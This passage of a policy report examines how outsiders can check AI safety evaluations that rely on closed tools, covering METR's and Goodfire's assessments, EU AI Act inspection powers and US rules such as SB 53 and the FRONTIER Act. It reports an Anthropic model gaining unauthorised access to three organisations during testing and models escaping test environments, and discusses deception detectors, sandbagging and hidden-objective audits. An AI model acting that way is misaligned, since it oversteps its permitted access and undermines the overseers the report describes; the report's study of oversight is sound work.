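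Her last reason, that readers should be able to judge the evaluators, applies to both. Readers of the Anthropic assessment can examine how METR analysed the benchmark index, but not how it interpreted the evidence it relied on most.

### When the evaluator's own methods are closed

Evaluators also withhold some details of their own work. Cotra says METR published an appendix on its methods in the Hugging Face investigation but "did not share our prompts (and certainly not our code)." She says limited time and the need to negotiate redactions generally make full transparency difficult. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can.

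The prompts matter more than that suggests, because AI did much of the reading. The team used a classifier to sort the agents' messages by purpose and combined two categories that the classifier was especially unreliable at telling apart. Readers can see that decision but not the instructions that defined the categories. If METR's prompts were published, outsiders still couldn't repeat the analysis without the transcripts, but they could check the instructions for gaps like the one in Goodfire's grading of the Andromeda answers.

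METR (2026) open-sourced Hawk, its platform for running large evaluations, and it also publishes its test agents. For work on an unreleased model, it makes a copy of its code that only the people on that project can see, which protects the AI company's information. METR could publish a cleaned version afterwards or, if that takes too much work, at least let another evaluator inspect the code.

Goodfire has a stronger commercial reason for secrecy because it sells its interpretability tools. If it used a private probe to assess an OpenAI model and reported that it found no deception, OpenAI could withhold the model's activations and Goodfire could withhold the probe. Even if OpenAI waived every redaction, readers couldn't check the result without the probe.

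Goodfire also has an interest in the result, because a successful assessment would advertise its products. OpenAI could be a valuable customer or even buy the company, which it has already considered. Anthropic's standard for its own evaluators rules out financial dependence. OpenAI's readers need to know at least whether Goodfire sells anything to OpenAI and whether acquisition talks could resume.

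Using Goodfire still makes sense because few organisations have as much experience examining a model's activations. Goodfire could reduce the conflict by testing the same kind of probe on an open model and publishing that probe, its threshold and its errors. Outsiders could then check the method on the open model, but they would still have to take its performance on OpenAI's model on trust.

### Stating how strong an audit was

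"Independent assessment" can mean a few days with one document or eleven weeks with internal data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish between such assessments. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

METR's engagements are far from the top of that scale. METR wrote of a review in 2025 that the practices it used would not be robust against a developer who tried to game them. At OpenAI, the team noticed that the data it had received were incomplete, and the company supplied more, but a dishonest company could have supplied an incomplete set that looked complete. To reach the highest level, auditors would have to confirm independently that they had seen all the relevant records.

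A level of assurance describes what the auditor could verify, but readers also need to know how much of the evidence they can see themselves. For example, METR saw far more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but readers can examine much more of what it found at OpenAI. If companies start to advertise their assurance levels, they should include a redaction statement like METR's.

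## What EU notified bodies and the AI Office may inspect

An embedded evaluator sees only what the company has agreed to show, but the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives some assessors a legal right to inspect. The Act has one set of rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or recognises faces, and another for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Depending on the product, the assessor may be the maker, a notified body, or the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

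The Act doesn't require companies to get an interpretability tool approved before relying on it. Assessors examine a tool only when it is part of a product or part of the evidence about a product.

### Which products need an outside assessor

Most makers of high-risk systems assess their own products. The European Commission's *Article 43* page assigns self-assessment to AI used in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The maker checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and declares that the system complies. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale. Essential services include credit scoring, so the maker of a program like the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would assess it alone.

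The rules are stricter for biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by bodily traits or recognise their emotions. Makers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that the Commission has officially recognised) or substitutes called common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the role of the notified body.

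AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products goes through the assessment that the product's own safety law requires. General-purpose models have no such assessment. Their developers must write documentation, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for "systemic" risks and reduce them, under the AI Office's supervision. So a notified body will not normally examine a closed deception detector that a company cites as evidence that its chatbot is safe.

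| What the company sells | Who assesses it | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, credit or exams | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | A notified body, or the maker if it has fully applied official standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

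An amending law postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, which were originally August 2026 and August 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those deadlines.

The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also makes a large exception for older products. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a face recognition system to shops in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without a notified body's review. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

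When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office usually supervises the system too. If the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission must delegate it to a notified body, and the company pays for it.

### The notified body's review, step by step

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the review that most biometric systems will need until harmonised standards are ready.

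1. The maker picks a notified body and applies to it, declaring that it has not made the same application elsewhere. It submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality management.
2. The notified body decides whether the quality management meets the Act's requirements.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a remote connection.
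4. It may demand more evidence or further tests from the maker. If the maker's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons for the request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.
6. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data broke the rules, the maker has to retrain the system before applying again.
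7. It audits the maker periodically and reviews any change that could affect compliance.

A notified body gets the data early and the weights last, if at all. This order makes sense for some problems. In the auditing game with a hidden objective, the training data helped auditors far more than the activations did. But the fifth step could cause arguments, because a maker can nearly always suggest one more test that doesn't involve the weights. The Annex doesn't define "reasonable means", set a deadline for access, or mention permission to fine-tune the model, which was the most useful form of access in the sandbagging game.

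The maker chooses and pays its notified body, much as AI companies choose their embedded evaluators. But a notified body is in a stronger position than METR because it can refuse a certificate that the maker needs. Notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, so a maker can't hide a refusal from the next one it approaches.

The public will learn little from the assessment. The maker must put a copy of the certificate in an EU database, most of which is public, but it doesn't have to publish the assessor's reasoning.

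### A face recognition system with a secret explanation tool

Suppose a company sells casinos a camera system that compares each visitor's face with photographs of people who have banned themselves from gambling, and alerts the staff to a match. The company says that skin colour plays no part in the matches. Its evidence comes from a closed tool, bought from another firm, that produces a heat map of the parts of the picture that led to each match. No harmonised standards are available yet, so a notified body has to assess the system.

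Whether anyone has to check the tool depends on how the company uses it. If casino staff see the heat maps, the tool is part of the product. The Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to interpret its output correctly, and mentions interpretation tools as one way to help them. The notified body would have good reason to ask whether the heat maps mislead people. The Act also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but the second check adds little if both rely on the same misleading heat map.

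If the company uses the tool only in its own laboratory, the tool is just a source of evidence. The documentation has to describe the company's test procedures and how it used other firms' tools in development. The notified body can ask for more evidence or decide that the heat maps prove nothing. But its last-resort right of access covers "the training and trained models of the AI system", and a separate explanation program that never leaves the laboratory is arguably not part of that system. The notified body could therefore obtain the weights of the face recognition model and still have no right to inspect the tool itself.

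Under the amended Act, a firm that supplies tools "used or integrated in" a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply, and can be fined if it doesn't. It isn't clear whether a tool used only for testing counts. Suppliers of tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, which makes sense because the maker can inspect an open tool without an agreement.

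The notified body might not need the tool, because it could measure directly how often the system wrongly flags visitors from each group. Suppose the true rates are 0.1% for light-skinned visitors and 0.3% for dark-skinned ones. Testing 1,000 faces from each group should produce about one false alarm for light-skinned visitors and three for dark-skinned ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testing 10,000 from each should produce about 10 and 30, which would be strong evidence of a real difference.

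Such a test shows whether the system treats the groups differently, which matters most to inspectors. It doesn't show that the model ignores skin colour. To make that stronger claim, a company needs a validated tool. It could also drop the claim and rely on the error rates.

### When a laboratory has to validate its method

The usual standard for validating a test method is ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory that wants accreditation must show that it follows the standard. It must validate any non-standard method, including those it developed itself, and any standard method it uses outside the intended scope. Validation means showing that the method is good enough for a particular use. The laboratory records what the method needs to achieve, how it tested this, what it found, and whether the method is fit for that use. If a later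 change to the method affects the validation, the laboratory must validate the method again.

ISO/IEC 17025 suggests techniques such as measuring known references, varying the conditions and comparing results with another method or laboratory. To validate the heat maps, a laboratory could train small face recognition models that respond only to a sticker on the cheek, and check that the maps point to the sticker. It could run the tool on a model with random weights, where a convincing map would be a bad sign. It could also blur the pictures slightly to see whether the maps change, and repeat all these tests on each new version of the casino's system.

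A laboratory could do all this with a closed tool, as long as the supplier let it run the tool on models of its choice. ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't require the laboratory to read the tool's source code or publish its validation records. An outsider would usually know only that the laboratory was accredited for the method.

The AI Act doesn't require makers to use an accredited laboratory, so the company in the example could produce its heat maps without following ISO/IEC 17025. If the notified body hired a laboratory whose accreditation covered the heat maps, the laboratory would have to validate them. ISO/IEC 17025 accepts ordinary commercial software, used as intended, as sufficiently validated, and the supplier might cite this exception. However, the exception is meant for programs such as spreadsheets, which handle results, and would be hard to justify for a tool whose output is the result.

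### Unfinished standards and few assessors

Harmonised standards could eventually specify how to test an explanation tool, but they are late. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a paper on AI in medical devices, warned that the delay would cause compliance problems and extra costs for developers and notified bodies. The first major draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025, and the European standards organisations were then aiming to publish the main set by the end of 2026. The Commission must officially recognise each standard before a maker can use it to avoid assessment by a notified body.

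*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a technical report by European standards writers, reviews the methods and tools assessors use and the difficulties specific to AI. It can help an assessor choose a method, but it isn't a standard that a maker can comply with.

By early 2026, EU countries had designated at most a small number of notified bodies under the AI Act. The Commission keeps the current list in a public database called NANDO. Each designation has codes for the types of AI it covers, such as emotion recognition or machine learning on images. The codes describe products and techniques, so a maker can't tell from them whether a notified body has anyone who can evaluate an explanation tool.

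There is no well-known public account of a notified body reviewing a closed interpretability tool under the AI Act. The duties that would lead to such a review don't apply until December 2027. Even then, confidentiality rules will keep most reviews out of public view.

### What medical-device assessors ask about AI

Notified bodies have more experience with medical devices, where they have reviewed AI for years under older laws. Team-NB, their European association, published a questionnaire on AI in 2024, based on one by German notified bodies. Its questions cover the device's purpose, the source of the training data, who labelled them and how, how the manufacturer kept training and test data apart, why it chose its model and quality measures, and how it will watch for problems after sale. Several of these questions would be just as useful to an outsider checking a deception detector.

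According to the questionnaire, notified bodies consider that devices that continue to learn while in use can be certified only if the manufacturer can keep them within the limits it has validated. Detectors pose a similar problem, because they may do worse on the next release than on the one they were tested on.

In June 2025, EU medical-device and AI authorities published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the medical-device laws and the AI Act apply together. AI in a medical device is high-risk under the Act only if the device already needs assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer can write a single set of technical documentation for both laws, and one notified body can assess compliance with both. The guidance predates the 2026 amendments, so its deadlines are out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the amended law, notified bodies for medical devices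 must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The conditions in Annex VII for access to data and trained models also apply to medical devices.

Medical manufacturers face a rule that would resolve the casino example. Most of them follow ISO 13485, a quality management standard that requires manufacturers to validate the software they use to run their quality system or to measure whether a product meets requirements. A manufacturer that used a closed heat-map tool to test a tumour detector would have to show that the tool was suitable for that purpose, and its notified body could ask for the records. The manufacturer would still be checking its own evidence, but it couldn't rely on the supplier's word alone. The AI Act's quality management rules require test and validation procedures for the AI system but don't expressly extend them to the tools used in the tests.

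Medical notified bodies don't normally publish their assessments either. For implants and the riskiest devices, the manufacturer has to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance after the notified body has checked it. Most AI software has no such summary. The summaries mainly report how well a device works in patients and aren't meant to let a reader examine the manufacturer's analysis tools.

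### What authorities can demand after a product is on sale

National market surveillance authorities check products already on the market, including those whose makers did their own compliance assessments. *Article 74* of the EU AI Act gives these authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their work. They can get the source code if they give reasons for the request, the code is necessary to assess compliance, and tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

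Authorities may need the trained weights rather than the source code, because a face recognition model's behavior, like a probe's, depends mostly on its weights. Article 74 doesn't mention weights. An older EU regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, lets authorities demand access to software embedded in a product when they need it to check compliance. That would probably cover the weights, but a company could dispute it.

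The older regulation also lets authorities buy a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. They can therefore test the version customers get, without warning the maker. Contract terms that forbid reverse engineering shouldn't stop a public authority from using a power the law gives it.

The AI Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises, such as a hiring product that OpenAI builds on its own model. It can also enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order the company to give access to the system and explain it. But it can enter only premises in the EU, and the leading American companies have most of their research staff and computers elsewhere.

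### Inspecting a general-purpose model

The Commission has its strongest rights of access over general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has requested isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including source code, and fine a company that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

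Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, access to a model can include its weights, the computers that run it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using it. That ability is enough to steer activations as well as read them. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, and the company must remove technical obstacles that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

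Under Annex VII, notified bodies may access a model's weights only as a last resort, but the Commission may request any access that suits the purpose of its evaluation. The Commission's terms would be much more useful to an auditor looking for a hidden objective.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions out of its next model's training. The evaluators have to keep their own records secure.

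It is less clear whether the Commission could inspect a closed tool that a company uses on its model. Article 92 is about access to the model, but if Anthropic's researchers routinely study Claude with private autoencoders, access equal to an employee's might reasonably include those autoencoders. The Commission can also request documents about a company's internal tests. Nobody has yet tested how far these powers go.

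The experts must be independent, which may be difficult for the Commission to ensure because the people who know most about examining these models often have contracts with AI developers. When it assesses independence, the Commission must consider any such contracts from at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire all have agreements with OpenAI, though these don't automatically disqualify them. A company can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it can't choose who examines it.

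Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 people. Generous rights of access won't achieve much without enough staff to read the transcripts.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

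Developers of models with systemic risk who sign the Code agree to have independent external evaluators test each model, with two exceptions. They can skip the test if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or safer. They can also skip it if they searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator, but then they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer still chooses the evaluator, so the Code doesn't remove the main worry about METR's and OpenAI's arrangements.

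Signatories also agree to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model after its release, including its raw reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. A developer normally can't delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless publishing sooner would increase a systemic risk. A similar limit would suit OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors.

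The Code separates what the AI Office sees from what the public sees. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a report for the AI Office on the risks it looked for, its test results, and why it considers the risk acceptable. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets the AI Office check, to a limited extent, whether the developer has interpreted the scores correctly. It also includes or links to the external evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. The developer can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it.

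The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A general description of the results and safeguards is enough, so the summary could say that a deception detector found nothing of concern without giving the detector's threshold or error rate, both of which the AI Office could request.

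### The enquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has had the power to fine general-purpose AI developers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of the whole system, because without reliable information the AI Office can't tell whether a developer is meeting its obligations.

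The first known test of these powers concerns the break-in at Hugging Face and a second incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first requests under the new powers covered security, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments that they can't break out of.

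By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can demand access to a model and, if the case is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach, order it off the market temporarily.

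The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think it therefore covers neither incident. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an escape doesn't count.

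People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption's scope matters for closed tools because companies use many of their most powerful ones on unreleased models. If the exemption covers these models completely, the AI Office may have to wait for a release before it can demand the evidence.

### Can companies use trade secrets to keep regulators out?

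Article 78, the Act's main confidentiality rule, requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" to assess risks and do their work. They must store the data securely and delete them when no longer needed. Deletion protects the company but could prevent a later reviewer from repeating the analysis.

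Gauci, the managing partner of a Maltese law firm, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that these rules let a company block or delay a regulator's access simply by claiming confidentiality, while the regulator has to prove that it needs the material. The post, on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, also says that the Act fails to distinguish between public disclosure and confidential disclosure to regulators. It calls for secure facilities, expert panels and a 30-day limit for companies to justify their claims.

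The complaint about the missing distinction is mostly wrong. Article 78 mainly governs what regulators do with trade secrets after obtaining them, so it would have little purpose if they couldn't obtain them. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) shows that the rules for general-purpose models have separate channels for regulators, firms that build on the model, and the public. Regulators can get detailed technical documentation in confidence, while the public gets only a summary of the training content. Gauci also quotes Article 78 as saying that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words are not in the Article.

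Article 92 contradicts the claim about obstruction even more directly, at least for general-purpose models, because it includes no exception for trade secrets. The procedural rules, adopted after Gauci wrote, also provide some of the mechanisms that Gauci found missing. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each confidentiality claim in its submitted documents. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential.

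When the Commission uses one company's evidence to accuse another, named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions. They can't be employees of the accused company or share what they read with it. This is similar to the protective orders that American courts use for source code. But it exists to let the accused company defend itself, and independent researchers have no right to join.

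Gauci has a better case on high-risk systems, because the Act sets conditions on access to trained models and source code. It doesn't define "strictly necessary" or set a timetable for resolving disputes with national authorities. A company that wanted to delay could argue about each condition in turn. Gauci's proposed deadline would help, as would a rule that the notified body decides when other means have failed.

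Margoni and King are more worried about what information the public gets. They think the Commission's template for training-data summaries leaves too many choices to the companies, and could produce summaries that are formally transparent but that nobody can use to verify anything. They want companies to prove that each secret needs protection and an independent authority to decide whether it does, as the EU Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

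*Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, a paper by Spina Alì and Yu on the draft Act, proposed borrowing from the regulation of medicines. The European Medicines Agency publishes clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug, after removing personal data and commercially confidential information. The company proposes the redactions, but the agency decides whether to accept them. The AI Office could treat developers' model reports in the same way and publish the error rates of a closed detector while keeping its weights secret.

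## How United States regulators treat closed methods

The United States has no general law like the EU's AI Act, so how much of a closed method a regulator can see depends on the industry. Regulators have the longest record in banking, consumer credit and medicine. The rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, date only from 2025.

### Banks that buy secret models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to spot money laundering, and they buy many of these models from companies that keep the workings secret. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed bought models in guidance known as SR 11-7. Banks were expected to validate a bought model much as they would their own, and to ask the vendor for evidence about the model's design, test results and limitations. If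 they couldn't see the code, they were expected to rely more on other checks, such as varying the inputs or comparing the results with another model's. They also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps its main idea. It accepts that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still treats it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data, have the model validated, and keep comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

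Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for loans. Suppose a secret score predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 300 do. Chance would normally move the total by only about 14 either way, so the bank knows the score is wrong without seeing the code. A company with a deception detector can't check it this way, because it has no record of the lies the detector missed.

The guidance also mentions interpretability measures as a practical way to validate models whose theory is hard to evaluate. It defines a "model" broadly enough that an explanation tool might count as one. If so, a bank that used a closed tool to validate a closed score would have to validate the tool too.

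The guidance has little force because supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore does not cover a bank's chatbot, though it might cover a simple probe that monitors the chatbot. KPMG (2026) expects the agencies to ask the public for information about generative AI and AI agents. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

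Bank examiners can read a bank's validation records, but the public normally can't.

### Reasons for refusing credit

People who are refused credit have a right to learn why, which most people affected by a secret method lack. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must give them the specific main reasons, or tell them that they can ask for these. Saying that they failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The lender must give the reasons that actually affected the decision, but doesn't have to explain how they affected it. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender can't excuse itself by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand.

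The duty falls on the lender, so a vendor can keep its formula secret only if it supplies usable reasons with the score. The patented Equifax method supplies them as explanatory codes attached to the score.

The reasons a lender gives for rejecting an applicant can be accurate and still depend on what the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose a credit score gives up to 100 points for payment history and up to 70 for length of credit record. A rejected applicant has 50 points for payment history and 40 for length of record, while applicants who barely pass average 60 and 65. The applicant's larger shortfall is in payment history when compared with the maximum scores (50 points versus 30), but in length of record when compared with applicants who barely pass (25 points versus 10).

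| Factor | Applicant | Below those who just pass | Below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Length of credit record | 40 | 25 | 30 |

The main reason is the applicant's short credit record when the comparison is with people who just pass, but payment history when it is with the maximum, as in Equifax's patent. The commentary accepts comparison with people who just pass, comparison with the average of all applicants, and other methods that give substantially similar results. The applicant sees only the reasons and can't tell which comparison produced them.

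### FinRegLab's test of explanation tools

Lenders that use machine learning often get these reasons from a separate explanation tool. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, tested such tools with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University. Their report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first appeared in 2022. It covered products from seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and open-source tools including LIME and SHAP.

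The team built models ranging from ordinary regression to more complex machine learning to predict default from credit bureau data, then used the tools to explain them. It checked whether the inputs a tool identified drove the model's prediction, and whether different tools identified the same inputs. It also tested whether the tools could help a lender find a model that treats groups more equally.

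Some of the tools reliably identified inputs that mattered to a refusal, but no tool was best at every task. The results also depended on how people used a tool and how well they understood the data. Finding and dropping the inputs most associated with a gap between groups did little to improve fairness. Automated searches through many alternative models found better combinations of accuracy and fairness.

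A 2023 update added tests of how well the tools help with model risk management, the subject of the bank guidance. FinRegLab also published a policy analysis that year.

The study shows that outsiders can compare closed explanation tools with open ones without reading anyone's code, as long as they control the target models. But the vendors took part voluntarily and knew that researchers would check their answers. The results also apply only to the versions tested.

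### What the Food and Drug Administration sees and publishes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, including more than a thousand that use AI. Manufacturers give the agency much more information than the public sees. For software, they normally submit a description of the design, an analysis of the risks, test results and a list of known bugs, but not the source code. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI devices to describe their training data, how they kept test data separate from it, and how well the device works for different groups of patients.

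Federal law forbids FDA staff to reveal trade secrets they learn when reviewing medical devices. For most devices, the public gets a short summary, usually written by the manufacturer. For the riskiest devices, the FDA publishes a longer summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness.

The short summaries can leave out basic facts. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had approved or cleared between 2015 and 2020. For 59 of them, the summary didn't say how many cases the manufacturer had tested the device on. The FDA may have known the number in every case, but a hospital comparing devices couldn't find it in those summaries. The 2025 draft suggests that manufacturers include a "model card", a short, standard description of a model and its performance, in the public summary.

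The FDA also evaluates tools used to test devices, which is a closer parallel to reviewing a closed interpretability tool. Under its Medical Device Development Tools programme, a developer can ask the FDA to "qualify" a tool for one stated purpose. Once the tool is qualified, device makers can use it for that purpose without justifying it again each time. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence, but the developer can keep the tool proprietary.

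In 2024 the FDA qualified a feature of the Apple Watch that estimates how much of the time the wearer has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Researchers can use it in clinical studies of devices that treat the condition. They don't need Apple's algorithm, because the FDA has reviewed evidence on how accurate the estimates are. The qualification covers only that use, so it wouldn't support using the same feature to diagnose patients.

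Something similar could work for a safety detector. A regulator could qualify a closed classifier for detecting requests for help with weapons, publish its error rates, and leave its weights secret. A deception detector would be a poor candidate for now, because there is no trusted reference test to check it against.

The FDA also writes its own evaluation tools and gives many of them away. One, called iMRMC, analyses studies in which several doctors read the same set of scans. Another, VICTRE, simulates patients, X-ray machines and the people who read the images. In 2018 FDA researchers used it to compare two kinds of breast imaging on 2,986 simulated patients, and their conclusion agreed with the result of a trial on real patients. Manufacturers can run the agency's open tools before they apply, and anyone who doubts a result can check the code for mistakes.

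### What California and New York let AI companies redact

The main American laws on frontier AI rely on documents that companies publish about themselves. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers in this group with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

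A company can redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The company must keep the redacted information for five years.

SB 53 doesn't require the company to send anyone the unredacted version. Large developers do send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports. California's attorney general can sue over violations and, in an investigation, could seek the unredacted version, which the company must keep for five years. A researcher who thinks a redaction hides a weak detector has no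 right to ask for a review.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have let companies redact the published copy of their safety protocol, but the state's attorney general and homeland security officials could have requested a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The bill would also have required companies to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to replicate them. A company could have met that requirement without publishing anything, and an investigator could later have checked whether the test worked as described.

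Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces most of the original text with rules modelled on California's, including those on redactions. It also creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee developers.

### Independent evaluation under the FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would give the federal government the unredacted documents. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

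The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set two levels of outside checking. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, which it calls "large", would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor could see unredacted material, but the company could require the auditor to read it on company premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. Those terms resemble the ones Cybergenetics first offered for its DNA software.

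"Very large" developers are those that, over three years, have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. They would also need an outside organisation to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

1. An evaluator applies for a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It must describe its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry.
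2. The developer chooses a licensed evaluator and gives it prompt access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.
3. At least every six months, the evaluator sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report must describe the methods used and any important limits on access.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond. The evaluator then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate.
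5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions.
6. If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary reviews it within 30 days and may read the original.

The third step would change the balance of power most. When METR investigated OpenAI and Anthropic, each company could remove material before any outsider saw the report. Under the bill, a government official would get the full report at the same time as the company, so the company couldn't soften it first. The sixth step would let someone other than the company make the final decision on redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic.

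The table compares the bill with the state laws. The New York row describes the text of June 2025, before the amendments.

| Document | Must explain redactions | Must keep the original for | Who can see the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents under SB 53 | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | 5 years | Nobody automatically |
| Safety protocol under the 2025 RAISE text | No | The model's time in use plus 5 years | State officials, on request, apart from redactions required by federal law |
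| Company documents under the FRONTIER Act | Yes | At least 5 years | The Under Secretary |
| Evaluators' reports under the FRONTIER Act | Yes | At least 5 years | The Under Secretary, and the US Attorney General on request |

The bill would do less for independent researchers, who couldn't start a dispute over a redaction or use the Freedom of Information Act to get the evaluators' reports from the government.

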